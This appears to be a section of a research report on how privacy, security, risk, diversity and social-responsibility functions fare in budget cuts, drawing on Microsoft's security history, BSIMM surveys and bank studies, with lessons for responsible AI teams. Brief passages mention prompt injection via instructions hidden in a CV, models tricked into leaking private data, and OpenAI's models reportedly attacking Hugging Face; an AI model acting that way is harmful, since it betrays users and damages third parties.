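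Teresa Troester-Falk, who founded the consultancy BlueSky PrivacyStack, recommends deciding which AI tasks the privacy office should keep, which it must learn, which it should pass to another department and which the company should buy help for. For example, privacy staff might require a bias test, but data scientists should choose the method and run it. Security staff should test whether an attacker can manipulate the model. But the right department may be overloaded or not exist, so the privacy office takes the task by default. Troester-Falk warns that this can dilute the privacy function over time.

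Ordinary measures of cuts would miss that dilution. If a privacy office of ten people keeps every post but spends 30% of its time on AI, its relative cut is zero, but it has the equivalent of only seven people left for privacy. If the same company has closed an AI ethics team of six, someone is still responsible for that work, but the equivalent of three privacy staff, who also have to handle deletion requests, have replaced six specialists.

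At the recruitment company, the privacy office might require a test of the applicant-ranking tool for unfair effects, while the data scientists who could run it report to the product director, who wants to launch in six weeks. If each side assumes the other has checked how the tool treats career breaks, the check won't get done. Troester-Falk advises companies to write handovers between departments into their governance documents, because spoken agreements rarely last through staff changes or reorganisations.

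## Security organisations: central groups, embedded staff and reporting lines

Before Microsoft's mass layoffs of 2014, its security reviewers had something close to a binding veto over launches. None of the AI ethics teams that companies closed between 2022 and 2024 is known to have had that power, so Microsoft is a rare example of what happens to a powerful central office when its company makes deep cuts. Microsoft broke up the group in charge of the reviews but kept the reviews.

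### How Microsoft's reviewers got their power

Customers pushed Microsoft into taking security seriously. According to CyBOK's *Secure Software Lifecycle*, attackers kept exposing weaknesses in Microsoft's web server in the early 2000s, and the research firm Gartner took the rare step of advising companies to stop using it. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the chairman and chief software architect, emailed all employees about a plan called Trustworthy Computing. If they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". *Gates* (Fisher, 2002) described the plan as an all-out effort to repair the company's reputation.

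Microsoft gave a central group the job of carrying it out. The company already had a security team, the Secure Windows Initiative, but that team's reviews became compulsory only after the memo. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), written by two Microsoft security employees, explains how the new process worked.

A product team contacted the central team at the planning stage and got a security adviser, known inside the company as a "security buddy", who stayed until release. The product team listed what an attacker might want from the software and how they might get it, and used the list to decide which code to check hardest. Before release, the central team carried out a Final Security Review, in which it interviewed the developers and rechecked bugs they had dismissed as harmless. For major products, it also tried to break into the software.

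The adviser therefore had the same early access as an embedded analyst but belonged to the central team. By 2005 Microsoft was making the process compulsory for almost any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. Stand-alone games for very young children were exempt.

According to Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 version of its release rules published for other developers, a product that didn't meet the requirements could not ship if the adviser wouldn't accept a compromise, unless higher management decided otherwise. In such cases, the adviser and the product team wrote a joint report on the risk, which typically went to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security across the company. A team that released software without approval faced "very serious consequences".

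Executives could overrule the adviser, but they had to do it knowingly, with the risk in writing, whereas a product director can overrule an ordinary ethics adviser by doing nothing. Microsoft normally added requirements only every six months, with notice, so that product teams could plan for them. It cautioned that the published rules were not an exact account of its internal process. Without a count of delayed launches, it's also hard to know how often advisers used their power.

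According to Lipner and Howard, the Final Security Review had a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003. In the two years after the system's release, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin (a public notice of a flaw and its fix) for the new version of its web server, the product that Gartner had told companies to drop.

Lipner and Howard also compared bulletins for two other products before and after a security drive, and found the results encouraging but not yet conclusive. An older product may have fewer flaws left to find, so its bulletin count might have fallen anyway. They acknowledged that the early drives disrupted product schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management. The reviewers' power came from that support and a compulsory process, as well as from their place in the company.

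### The break-up of 2014

In July 2014 Microsoft announced 18,000 job cuts, about 14% of its workforce, according to iTnews' *Microsoft restructures Trustworthy Computing team*. In September it laid off 2,100 people, including an undisclosed number from the Trustworthy Computing group. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) described the group as effectively shut down. The remaining security staff joined the Cloud and Enterprise division under Scott Guthrie, and the remaining privacy staff joined the legal department under Brad Smith, according to eWeek's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* and Infosecurity Magazine's *End of an Icon*.

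Scott Charney, who led the group, gave a different account in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014). He would keep leading Trustworthy Computing inside the cloud division, and the team would remain responsible for the security development process across the company. He wrote that Microsoft had designed its security methods for boxed products released every three years, and that they no longer suited a company that constantly updated cloud services. OpenAI's Mark Chen made a similar argument in 2026 for putting safety teams under research. Charney also insisted that he had designed the changes himself and that Microsoft hadn't lost interest in security. An executive staying at the company would be unlikely to say otherwise, but the team's company-wide role is a commitment that can be checked. It is also more than Microsoft's ethics and society team kept in 2023.

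Both accounts can be right. The group stopped being a separate unit and some of its people lost their jobs, but the duty to review products remained. Other departments' dependence seems to have protected the required review more than the office in charge of it.

The group's relative cut is unknown because its losses aren't public. It would also depend on which layoffs the group was compared with. If the group lost 14% of its staff, its relative cut would be 1 when measured against all 18,000 job cuts, but nearly 9 when measured against only September's 2,100, which were about 1.6% of the workforce.

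The move also made the reviewers less independent when they reviewed cloud services, because they now answered to the same executive as the developers. Those services were central to Microsoft's plans for its future. The reviewers were still outsiders when they reviewed software from other divisions.

### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

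The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They could use it to forge the tokens that prove to an email system that a user has logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this. That year, after a large cloud outage, it also stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had no automatic system to replace them. A separate flaw let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open the accounts of companies and governments. Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained the key.

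The Board thought Microsoft had drifted away from Gates's 2002 memo, and the break-up of the group that the memo had created may partly explain why. The Board found that Microsoft's corporate culture gave security investment too low a priority, and suggested that the company consider holding back new cloud features so that they wouldn't compete with security for resources. A central group with its own budget and an executive to speak for it might have protected security's resources better than a team inside the cloud division.

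But the Board's report came nearly ten years after the break-up, and its findings on culture don't mention the 2014 reorganisation. Microsoft stopped replacing the keys almost seven years after that reorganisation. Some of the failings also date from before the break-up. The whole industry had warning of the danger from attacks on identity systems in 2009 and 2011, and the Board found that other major cloud providers had worked to address it in their system designs while Microsoft had not done enough. The central group lasted for several years after those attacks.

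Microsoft's chief information security officer, who was in charge of the company's own defences, kept the title for 14 years, through the break-up and until the shake-up that followed the attack. Over the same period, the business moved for unrelated reasons from selling software to running it for customers. A review before each release could have caught the flaw that let a consumer key open government accounts, but it would have been much less likely to catch the decision to stop replacing old keys, because that decision didn't involve a release.

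The Board compared Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle, and described technical controls that each of the other three used. This is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better, but it doesn't show that the other companies placed their security staff better. Showing that would also require comparing reporting lines at all four companies.

### Deputies in the product groups

Microsoft began reorganising before the Board reported. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Soon afterwards, Charlie Bell, then head of security, replaced the long-serving chief information security officer with Igor Tsyganskiy, who had joined from an investment firm four months earlier (SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Hires New CISO in Major Security Shakeup*).

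By September 2024 Microsoft had named 13 deputy security officers in its product groups. According to GeekWire, they report to Tsyganskiy's central office. In theory this gives them early access without making their careers depend on a product director. Ten years earlier, Microsoft had broken up a central group partly to bring security closer to engineering. The new structure also places security officers close to engineering, but under central control.

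In practice the deputies may be less independent than they appear on the organisation chart. Only four of the 13 were new staff, and the other nine were existing employees with adjusted duties, according to IT Brew (2024). Mark Russinovich, for example, is both a deputy security officer and the chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An engineer that senior can get problems fixed quickly, but he may also have to decide whether security or a new feature comes first while being responsible for both.

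Microsoft said the initiative took up the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, or about one in six of its roughly 200,000 employees. The figure measures engineers' time, not new security posts, but it is still about 100 times Microsoft's 2023 count of nearly 350 people working on responsible AI.

The structure has kept changing. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense* reports that Tsyganskiy later promoted two people to run large parts of the work, one for core infrastructure and the other for operations and compliance. The staff who attack Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses still report directly to him.

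### Whether the security chief's boss matters

The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee security themselves. In February 2026 the chief executive, Nadella, announced in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that a new head of security, Hayete Gallot, would report to him. Bell moved to a job improving engineering quality, also reporting to Nadella.

Reporting directly to the chief executive should help a head of security in a dispute with a product group, because the appeal doesn't have to go through a rival. But Gallot's job is partly commercial. Nadella's announcement also covered the growth of Microsoft's security products, and Gallot came from running customer experience at Google's cloud business. Few chief executives would close a department that brings in revenue, but the revenue can also conflict with the department's purpose. The State Department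 discovered the 2023 attack through detailed activity logs, which it had only because it paid Microsoft for a premium licence. The Board told cloud companies to stop charging extra for such logs.

One company's experience isn't enough to tell whether having the security chief report to the chief executive makes systems safer. Comparing many companies can make this reporting line look dangerous even if it does no harm, because companies often reorganise after an attack, as Microsoft did. Suppose the security chief reports to the technology chief at 100 companies, and 20 of them are hacked. Half of those 20 then move the security chief up to the chief executive. A survey the following year would find that all 10 companies with the higher reporting line had been hacked, compared with 10 of the other 90 (11%), even though every hack happened before the move.

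A researcher can avoid this mistake by recording the reporting line first and then counting later attacks. The count is still an imperfect measure, because a well-funded security team discovers attacks that a weak one would miss. Microsoft didn't detect the 2023 intrusion itself, and its record that summer would have looked better if the State Department hadn't been watching its own logs. Attacks reported by outsiders, or the time a company takes to fix a known flaw, would be fairer measures.

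Company size also makes security structures hard to compare. In *The Evolution of Security Organization Design* (2025), which draws on surveys of about 1,500 security chiefs and staff, the advisory firm IANS found that companies with revenue between $50 million and $1 billion typically have only three to 15 full-time security staff. A team of three is too small to put a deputy in every product group. IANS also found that the maturity of a security organisation is strongly related to company size. A comparison of structures that doesn't allow for size will therefore partly compare large companies with small ones, which also differ in how attractive they are to hackers and in many other ways.

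### Security champions

Most companies can't afford a security specialist for every product team, so many use a hub-and-spoke structure that relies on volunteer developers. These volunteers, known as security champions, learn the basics from a small central group and advise their own teams on top of their main jobs, much as Microsoft's "Responsible AI Champs" do. At the imagined recruitment company, a champion might notice that the CV upload form also accepts programs disguised as CVs, and fix it the same day.

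The main figures on champions come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey of how companies secure their software. Black Duck, formerly part of the software company Synopsys, publishes the survey and sells both security tools and the assessments. Assessors interview people at each company and decide which of about 120 activities it performs. This is more reliable than a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves, but participants chose to be assessed, so they probably take security more seriously than most companies.

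The fifteenth edition of Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* reports that 67 of 121 companies (55%) had a champions programme and 69 (57%) required security staff to sign off software before release. Even in this group of companies keen on security, more than four in ten could release a product without security's formal approval. About 90% had set up security checkpoints in their development process, but only about 60% enforced them, which resembles the gap between formal structure and actual practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

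*Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, analyses the survey's data on 211 companies up to April 2020. Migues created BSIMM and worked for its publisher, but the other two were at universities. The paper gives the following sizes, based on each company's latest assessment.

| Group | Lowest tenth | Median | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 100 | 800 | 7,500 |
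| Central security group | 1 | 6 | 35 |
| Champions | 0 | 0 | 78 |

The median central group had six people, and the median development staff had 800. At least half of the companies had no champions.

Central groups and developers both did more security work over time, although Weir and colleagues had expected central groups to do less as developers took on more. Central groups cut back slightly on tasks such as reviewing code and spent more effort on standards, training and rules that applied across the company. The share with a board to review standards rose from 27% to 52% in about four years.

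When Microsoft and Meta closed AI ethics teams, both said that people in product groups would carry on the work. In security, work inside product teams grew alongside a central group and didn't replace it. But the survey accepts only companies that have a central group, so it can't show how champions fare without one.

Champions are more common at companies with extensive security programmes. *BSIMM14* (Freeman, 2023) reports that companies with champions scored 25% higher on average. In the next edition, about 90% of the highest-scoring companies had a champions programme, compared with 32% of the lowest-scoring, according to Information Security Buzz.

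A small part of this gap is built into the score, because assessors count running a champions programme as an activity. A company without champions might score 36, and a score 25% higher would be 45, or nine more activities, only a few of which concern champions. Most of the gap probably reflects differences in money, age and size. Weir and colleagues found that the number of activities central groups performed correlated at 0.69 with the combined size of the central group and its champions, and at 0.56 with the size of the central group alone. Combined staffing therefore accounts for about 48% of the variation (0.69 squared); the article's figure of 69% is the unsquared correlation. As one would expect, companies with more security staff tend to do more security work, but the score doesn't measure how often anyone breaks in.

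### Security jobs in lean years

The same data include 70 companies assessed at least twice. None of them had dropped its central group between assessments without later starting another, but many had created or abandoned a network of champions.

The survival record overstates how well central groups last, because only companies that have one can be assessed. A company that closed its group for good would not have been assessed again. The other 141 companies in the data were assessed only once, and if 30 of them had closed their central groups, the record for repeat participants would still be perfect.

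The turnover among champions is more believable, since companies could report it and stay in the survey. It also suggests a weakness in the hub-and-spoke model, because champion networks in these companies disappeared while a central group was still there. Organisation theory suggests that champions may drop the duty once the central office has gone. Networks can also disappear without anyone losing a job, because volunteers get busy or their managers want the hours back.

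Central groups grew substantially between 2016 and 2018 and then, if anything, shrank slightly. Those figures end before the layoffs that began in 2022, and for the downturn the survey reports only the share of companies with each practice. Synopsys counted 71 of 130 companies (55%) with a champions programme and 77 (59%) with compulsory sign-off in the fourteenth edition, and the shares in the fifteenth were almost the same. Companies evidently weren't abandoning these practices in large numbers, although the participants differ between editions and the survey would still count a central group that had lost half its staff.

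Neither measure shows whether security staff lost proportionally fewer jobs than marketing or engineering staff. A fair comparison would use one company's layoff list to calculate the share of jobs cut in each department. It would also separate security staff who protect the company from those who build security products for sale, because the second group's jobs depend on customer demand.

### What security has that AI ethics lacks

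A veto is much easier to defend when both sides already accept the standard behind it, and security people can usually agree on what a serious flaw is. Microsoft's release rules graded vulnerabilities from "Low" to "Critical" and didn't let a product pass its final review with a known flaw in any of those grades, so an adviser who objected could point to the grade. An ethics reviewer who objects to the applicant-ranking tool has to persuade the product director that marking down career breaks is a harm, and that the harm is serious enough to delay the launch.

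Lipner and Howard conceded that it is very difficult to measure how secure software is, and Microsoft relied on substitutes such as the number of flaws that outsiders found after release. But security flaws do come to light, because attackers look for them and victims notice. Unfairness in a hiring tool is harder to detect, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to discover it, and the company holds the data.

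Bad security also harms the customers who buy the software. A company that bought Microsoft's web server in 2001 risked having its own website hacked, so it had good reason to listen to Gartner. If the ranking tool is unfair, the employer that buys it might worry about lawsuits or miss some good candidates, but most of the harm falls on the candidates, who have no contract with the software company and can't threaten to take their business elsewhere.

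The same difference affects insurance. A hacked company has to pay for investigators, lawyers and lost business, so an insurer that covers those bills has a reason to ask about security controls before setting a price. The security chief can then show executives how much a weaker team would cost the company. If the ranking tool is unfair but lawful, an insurer has nothing to price because there is no claim to pay.

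Governments and customers now ask for evidence of security as well. In the sixteenth BSIMM survey, Black Duck (2026) found that nearly 30% more organisations were producing lists of the components in their software, which it linked to government requirements for transparency. A customer can ask for such a list before signing a contract, and the product team then needs the people who produce it to make the sale. The company with the ranking tool would be in the same position if its customers insisted on a bias audit.

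Some AI risks already look like security problems. An attacker can trick a model into revealing private data, and in 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Security departments are taking on this kind of work. Black Duck found that AI was reshaping security priorities more than anything else, and one of the deputy security officers Microsoft introduced is responsible for AI. Staff who test how models can be attacked may be safest from budget cuts in a security department. At the recruitment company, security staff would check whether an applicant could move up the ranking by hiding instructions in a CV, but they would have no particular reason to check how the model ranks an honest applicant who took three years off to look after a child.

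## Statistical studies of risk, diversity and social responsibility functions

The security surveys cover well over a hundred companies, but they can't show whether companies with stronger security teams suffer fewer attacks. Researchers have learned more about bank risk officers, diversity staff and corporate social responsibility programmes, because they could compare dozens or hundreds of organisations on an outcome such as losses or promotions. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 also helped by putting many firms under strain at once. Nearly all of these studies are about influence, and their evidence on survival is mostly incidental.

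### Whom a bank's risk officer reports to

A chief risk officer watches for anything that could cause a bank heavy losses, such as bad loans or reckless trading. Chief executives usually want their banks to grow, and the quickest way is often to take more risk, so a risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to ask her own boss to slow down. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether the risk officer's reporting line affected how banks performed in the crisis.

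One study compared how US banks had organised risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It had data on reporting lines for 85 of the larger banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. After adjustment for differences such as size, capital and lending, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest. Where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower.

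These differences are enormous, but only seven banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of those six did 60 points worse than expected for some unrelated reason, the group's average would fall by 10 points. Given the paper's standard errors, the benefit of reporting to the board could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 41 points, and the penalty for reporting to the chief executive anywhere from almost nothing to 55 points.

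It is also hard to explain why banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than the other 72. Before the crisis, according to Aebi and colleagues, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief, so many of the 72 probably had a less senior officer. Pressure from a growth-minded chief executive is a poor explanation, because the finance chief normally reports to the same person. Perhaps it was the banks planning to take the biggest risks that wanted a senior risk officer at headquarters.

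Having the risk officer on the executive board did not by itself make a reliable difference to how well a bank did, either among the 85 banks or in a wider sample of 372. All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive also sat on the executive board.

Having a risk committee didn't help much either, unless it met often. In the paper's main estimate, a dedicated committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet more than six times a year to offset the 31 points, and the average one met about four times. This looks like decoupling, although banks that expected trouble may also have been quicker to set up a committee.

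The strongest rival explanation is that a board that wants to hear directly from the risk officer probably cares about risk in other ways too. It might have hired a cautious chief executive or turned down a profitable but dangerous line of business. The researchers showed that their result held when they accounted for each bank's performance in an earlier crisis, in 1998, but they acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the reporting line from that of unobserved traits of the banks. They also warned that their preferred structure, with the risk officer and chief executive both reporting to the board, might lower returns in normal years.

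### An index of risk officers' strength

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had a better way to deal with differences between banks, because they followed the same ones for up to 16 years. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how strong and independent the bank's risk management was, using six items:

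- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether she was an executive officer
- whether she was among the five highest-paid executives
- her pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The researchers combined the items using principal component analysis, which picks the weights that capture as much of the variation between banks as possible. If banks that make the risk officer an executive also tend to pay her well, both items are taken as signs of the same underlying strength and get large weights. An item unrelated to the others gets a small one. Researchers therefore don't have to decide whether pay matters more than committee meetings, but the items that vary together aren't necessarily the ones that make a bank safer.

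The pay item is partly guesswork, because companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. When the risk officer wasn't among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth. The index has no item for the reporting line, so a risk officer who reports to the board can get the same score as one who reports to the chief executive. It therefore measures status and the board's attention more than placement.

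The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or roughly its 12 worst days. It averaged 4.7% across all banks and years. A bank whose earlier index was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical gap between two banks) had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and better profits.

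Over the longer period, too, when a bank's own index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would reduce an average fall of 4.7% to about 4.1%. Because this compares each bank with itself, a permanent trait such as a cautious culture can't explain the result.

Some results were less robust. Banks with a high index seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this association largely disappeared once the researchers controlled more flexibly for bank size.

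Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether a cautious bank might choose both safer investments and a stronger risk officer. They found some support for this in the decade after the 1998 crisis, when banks that had suffered badly in it had weaker risk management and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. If risk management were mainly a response to danger, these banks should have improved the most. Following one bank over time doesn't fully separate the risk officer's effect from the bank's caution, because a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes couldn't account for the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli still thought the two explanations were very difficult to separate.

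Government supervision could also explain a link between a risk officer's authority and a bank's safety. A 2018 law freed some large American banks from part of their regulation. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) followed 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that those banks took more risk after the change. A bank's safety therefore depends partly on its supervisors, who may also press it to give the risk officer more authority.

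The same banks became more profitable and spent less on compliance. The drop in spending fits strategic contingencies theory, which predicts that a compliance function will shrink when legal pressure falls. But compliance spending includes software and consultants as well as salaries, so it's unclear how many people lost their jobs.

Bank risk officers did well in the crisis. In 1994 only 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 all of them did. The share whose risk officer was among the five best-paid executives rose from 11% in 1994 to 44% in 2009. Some of that growth may have occurred because weaker banks dropped out of the sample, and the figures don't cover junior risk staff.

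Still, it suggests that the cause of a downturn matters. The financial crisis came from the kind of danger that risk officers are hired to control, so it made them look more necessary. The technology downturn of 2022 had nothing to do with biased or dangerous AI, so it gave executives no new reason to value their ethics teams. A slump that followed a serious AI accident would be a closer parallel to the financial crisis.

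### Diversity staff, committees and training

Diversity staff are more like AI ethics teams than banks' risk officers are. Risk officers protect shareholders from losses, while diversity staff try to prevent unfairness to people who have little power over the company. Diversity staff also work under laws that leave employers a lot of discretion, and they bring in no obvious revenue.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared seven measures that employers use to get more women and Black people into management. They asked human resources managers at private workplaces when each measure had started and ended, then matched the answers to the annual reports on race, sex and job category that larger employers must send to the federal government. Their final sample covered 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002.

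Three of the measures made somebody responsible for results: appointing full-time diversity staff, setting up a committee drawn from different departments, and writing an affirmative action plan with annual goals. Two others, diversity training and feedback on diversity in managers' performance evaluations, were meant to change managers' behaviour. The table gives each group's average share of management just before an employer adopted a measure, and its estimated share with the measure in place.

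| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% to 17.1% | 1.4% to 1.6% | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Diversity committee | 23.0% to 26.2% | 1.4% to 1.8% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% to 14.2% | 1.7%, no change | 2.4% to 2.5% |
| Training for managers | 19.4%, no change | 1.7% to 1.6% | 2.2% to 2.3% |
| Diversity in managers' evaluations | 16.0% to 16.8% | 1.7%, no change | 2.4% to 2.2% |

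In a workplace with 100 managers, full-time diversity staff added about two managers from these groups, and a committee added nearly four. Training added almost none, and the small rise for Black men could easily be due to chance. But training worked better for white women at workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity.

The other two measures, mentoring and networking programmes, had mixed results. For example, mentoring helped Black women, but the share of Black men fell after firms introduced networking programmes. *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, Kalev and Dobbin's later work on more than 800 firms, again found that diversity taskforces worked, as did mentoring and recruitment programmes led by managers. It also found that policies that existed mainly on paper often backfired.

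A change of leadership is the most serious rival explanation. A new chief executive who cares about equality might appoint diversity staff and promote more women in the same year, and the promotions would be wrongly credited to the staff. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between employers. They also checked for unusual changes in the two or three years before an employer adopted a measure, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted it. The results barely changed. These checks make it unlikely that the effect arose only because progressive employers had both more diversity staff and more diverse managers, but a change in top management's attitude in the year of adoption could still explain part of it.

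Committees had a strong result, and they needn't employ anyone full time. Like the council in a hub-and-spoke structure, a committee has members who can take decisions back to their own departments. The study shows that assigning responsibility helps, but not where in the company to assign it, because it doesn't compare diversity staff who reported to the chief executive with those who reported to lawyers or human resources.

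Legal duties showed much the same pattern as internal policies. Federal contractors must pursue affirmative action, but becoming a contractor did not by itself lead to more diverse management. After a government compliance review, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose 8%, and the odds for Black men rose by a similar amount. After discrimination lawsuits, the odds rose for all three groups. If AI law works the same way, requiring companies to have an ethics process will achieve less than inspecting what the process has changed.

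Kalev and colleagues report that employers rarely dropped any of the measures, which is consistent with the history of antidiscrimination programmes that lasted longer than the enforcement behind them. But the survey recorded only whether a measure existed, not how many people worked on it. The typical respondent had been at the workplace for 11 years and may not have known about an office that opened and closed in the 1970s. The data end two decades before the technology layoffs of 2022, and long before the recent political campaign against diversity programmes in the United States.

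### Social responsibility when credit dried up

Corporate social responsibility covers what a company does for its employees, customers, neighbours and the environment beyond its legal duties. Companies seem likely to cut this work when money is short. This is hard to test because firms in financial trouble differ from healthy ones in many other ways.

Flammer and Ioannou (2021), in *Strategic management during the financial crisis*, separated the effects of financial trouble from those of bad management. In August 2007, the cost of borrowing jumped almost overnight. A company whose long-term loan ran out in July could replace it at the old rates, while a similar company whose loan ran out in September had to pay far more. The companies had usually agreed those dates years earlier, so which of them had to borrow at the higher rates was largely luck.

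They compared 288 US firms whose debt matured in the six months after the jump with 382 whose debt matured in the six months before it. Borrowing costs for the first group rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, which used up about 6% of their annual profits. Between 2007 and 2009, these firms cut their workforces by 2.3% relative to the second group and reduced investment in buildings and equipment. Their research spending and social responsibility ratings hardly changed.

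The study measured ratings rather than budgets or staff, because companies don't report social responsibility spending separately. The result is therefore less encouraging for ethics teams than it first appears. An outside firm produced the ratings by counting each company's "strengths", and the average company had fewer than two. A company could dismiss several people from its social responsibility office without losing any of its strengths. Flammer and Ioannou mention that Airbnb laid off about 1,900 of its roughly 7,500 staff during the COVID-19 pandemic and won wide praise for how it treated them.

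The finding of no change is also imprecise. The data are consistent with a fall of about 8% in the number of strengths, which is several times the cut in the workforce. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a strength isn't a job, but the result doesn't prove that social responsibility was safer than other work.

The results also differed between industries. Ratings held up at firms that sold to consumers, but the unlucky firms that sold mainly to other businesses lost about 0.12 of a strength relative to the lucky ones, or 7% of the average. Flammer and Ioannou attribute this to consumers caring more about a company's reputation than purchasing departments do. The imagined recruitment software company sells to employers, so on this evidence its ethics programme would be among those more exposed to cuts. A company with a popular consumer chatbot might have more reason to keep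 its programme.

According to *The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times* in strategy+business, Pratima Bansal and two co-authors found that the recession of 2008 and 2009 noticeably reduced companies' overall social responsibility activity, although some companies increased their strategic commitments.

Both studies can be right, because Flammer and Ioannou compared firms that the credit shock hit harder with firms that it hit less hard, during the same recession. If every firm had cut its social responsibility work by 10%, their method would have found no effect. Their result therefore suggests that extra financial pressure on one company doesn't lead it to cut this work. It doesn't show whether companies cut this work together in a general downturn, which is closer to what happened to technology companies in 2022.

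The finding on research may matter more for AI safety teams. Research spending held up on average, although firms in industries that do little research cut it. A safety team that counts as part of research, as OpenAI's now does, might share that protection. But a steady research budget doesn't protect every project, and Meta's research group Probability lost all its staff in the 2022 layoffs.

Companies that kept up both research and social responsibility did better after the crisis, though Flammer and Ioannou caution that this may not be cause and effect, since firms with better prospects could more easily afford both. *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* finds that companies with high social responsibility had stock returns four to seven percentage points higher during the crisis, but no advantage before or after it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that stronger risk management at banks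 was linked to higher share returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in ordinary years. If AI safety work is similar, an executive who cuts it in a good year will see no penalty in the share price, and may conclude the company never needed it.

### What carries over to AI teams

The finding most likely to apply to responsible AI is that making someone responsible helps. Kalev and colleagues argued that diversity work tends to have little effect when it is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", and their results support this. This is a reason to worry about Microsoft's and Meta's plans to leave ethics work to product teams if the plans meant only training and good intentions, but much less so if each product team got a person whose main job was to find harms, or if a committee with real authority oversaw the work. However, most AI harms are harder to count than, for example,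 the number of Black women promoted, which a diversity manager can see in the company's annual figures.

The bank evidence applies less well to responsible AI teams. Aebi and colleagues' result comes from 13 banks and concerns the head of a function, whereas most responsible AI staff are several levels below the board. Banks also bear much of the cost of their own mistakes, while an unfair but lawful ranking tool may cost its maker nothing. The comparison is closer for risks that would hurt the AI company itself, such as a model that leaks customers' data or attacks another firm. For those risks, a direct reporting line to the board seems a sensible precaution, provided the directors are independent enough to act on what they hear.

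Government examiners regularly inspect banks but not most AI companies. A bank's risk officer can warn executives that if they ignore a problem, the examiners will find it. An AI safety lead at a company without such examiners might have the same title, pay and reporting line but much less influence.

None of these studies directly tests how a team's placement affects its survival in budget cuts. Flammer and Ioannou note that they don't know which employees the firms laid off or why.

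### The data a study of AI teams would need

A researcher could adapt Ellul and Yerramilli's index to AI fairly easily. It would record whether a company has a head of responsible AI, how senior and well paid she is, and whether a board committee with relevant expertise meets often. It should record her reporting line and any power to delay a launch separately, because a combined score would hide the effect of placement. The dataset should also record whether the head of compliance reports to the general counsel. Comparing companies that separate compliance from legal with those that don't would help to show whether responsible AI staff need to be in the legal department or only need access to its lawyers.

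If central teams closed in 50% of companies during a downturn and embedded teams in 30%, a researcher would need about 90 companies with each arrangement to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Too few companies develop leading AI models to fill that sample, so the dataset would have to include banks, insurers, retailers and software firms that use AI in their products.

To study how placement affects a team's survival in budget cuts, a researcher would need payroll records showing each person's duties, department and manager from before the cuts until at least a year afterwards. She could then calculate a relative cut for each placement and distinguish dismissals from transfers.

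She could also make use of chance timing, as Flammer and Ioannou did. Many AI start-ups have to raise money from investors every year or two. If investors suddenly became cautious, she could compare companies that had raised money just before with those about to run out. This would show how a shortage of money affects responsible AI staff, but placement still wouldn't be random, since each company chose its own. The best evidence would come from companies that had both central and embedded staff when money ran short, because the same executives would decide which to keep.

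To measure an ethics team's influence, researchers need data that don't depend on how many problems the team finds. The diversity studies had such data because employers had to report workforce figures whether or not they had diversity staff. For recruitment software, outsiders could every year send each company's tool pairs of CVs identical except for a career break, and measure the gap in ranking. If the gap narrowed after a company moved its ethics staff, and stayed the same at similar companies that hadn't moved theirs, that would be good evidence that placement mattered.

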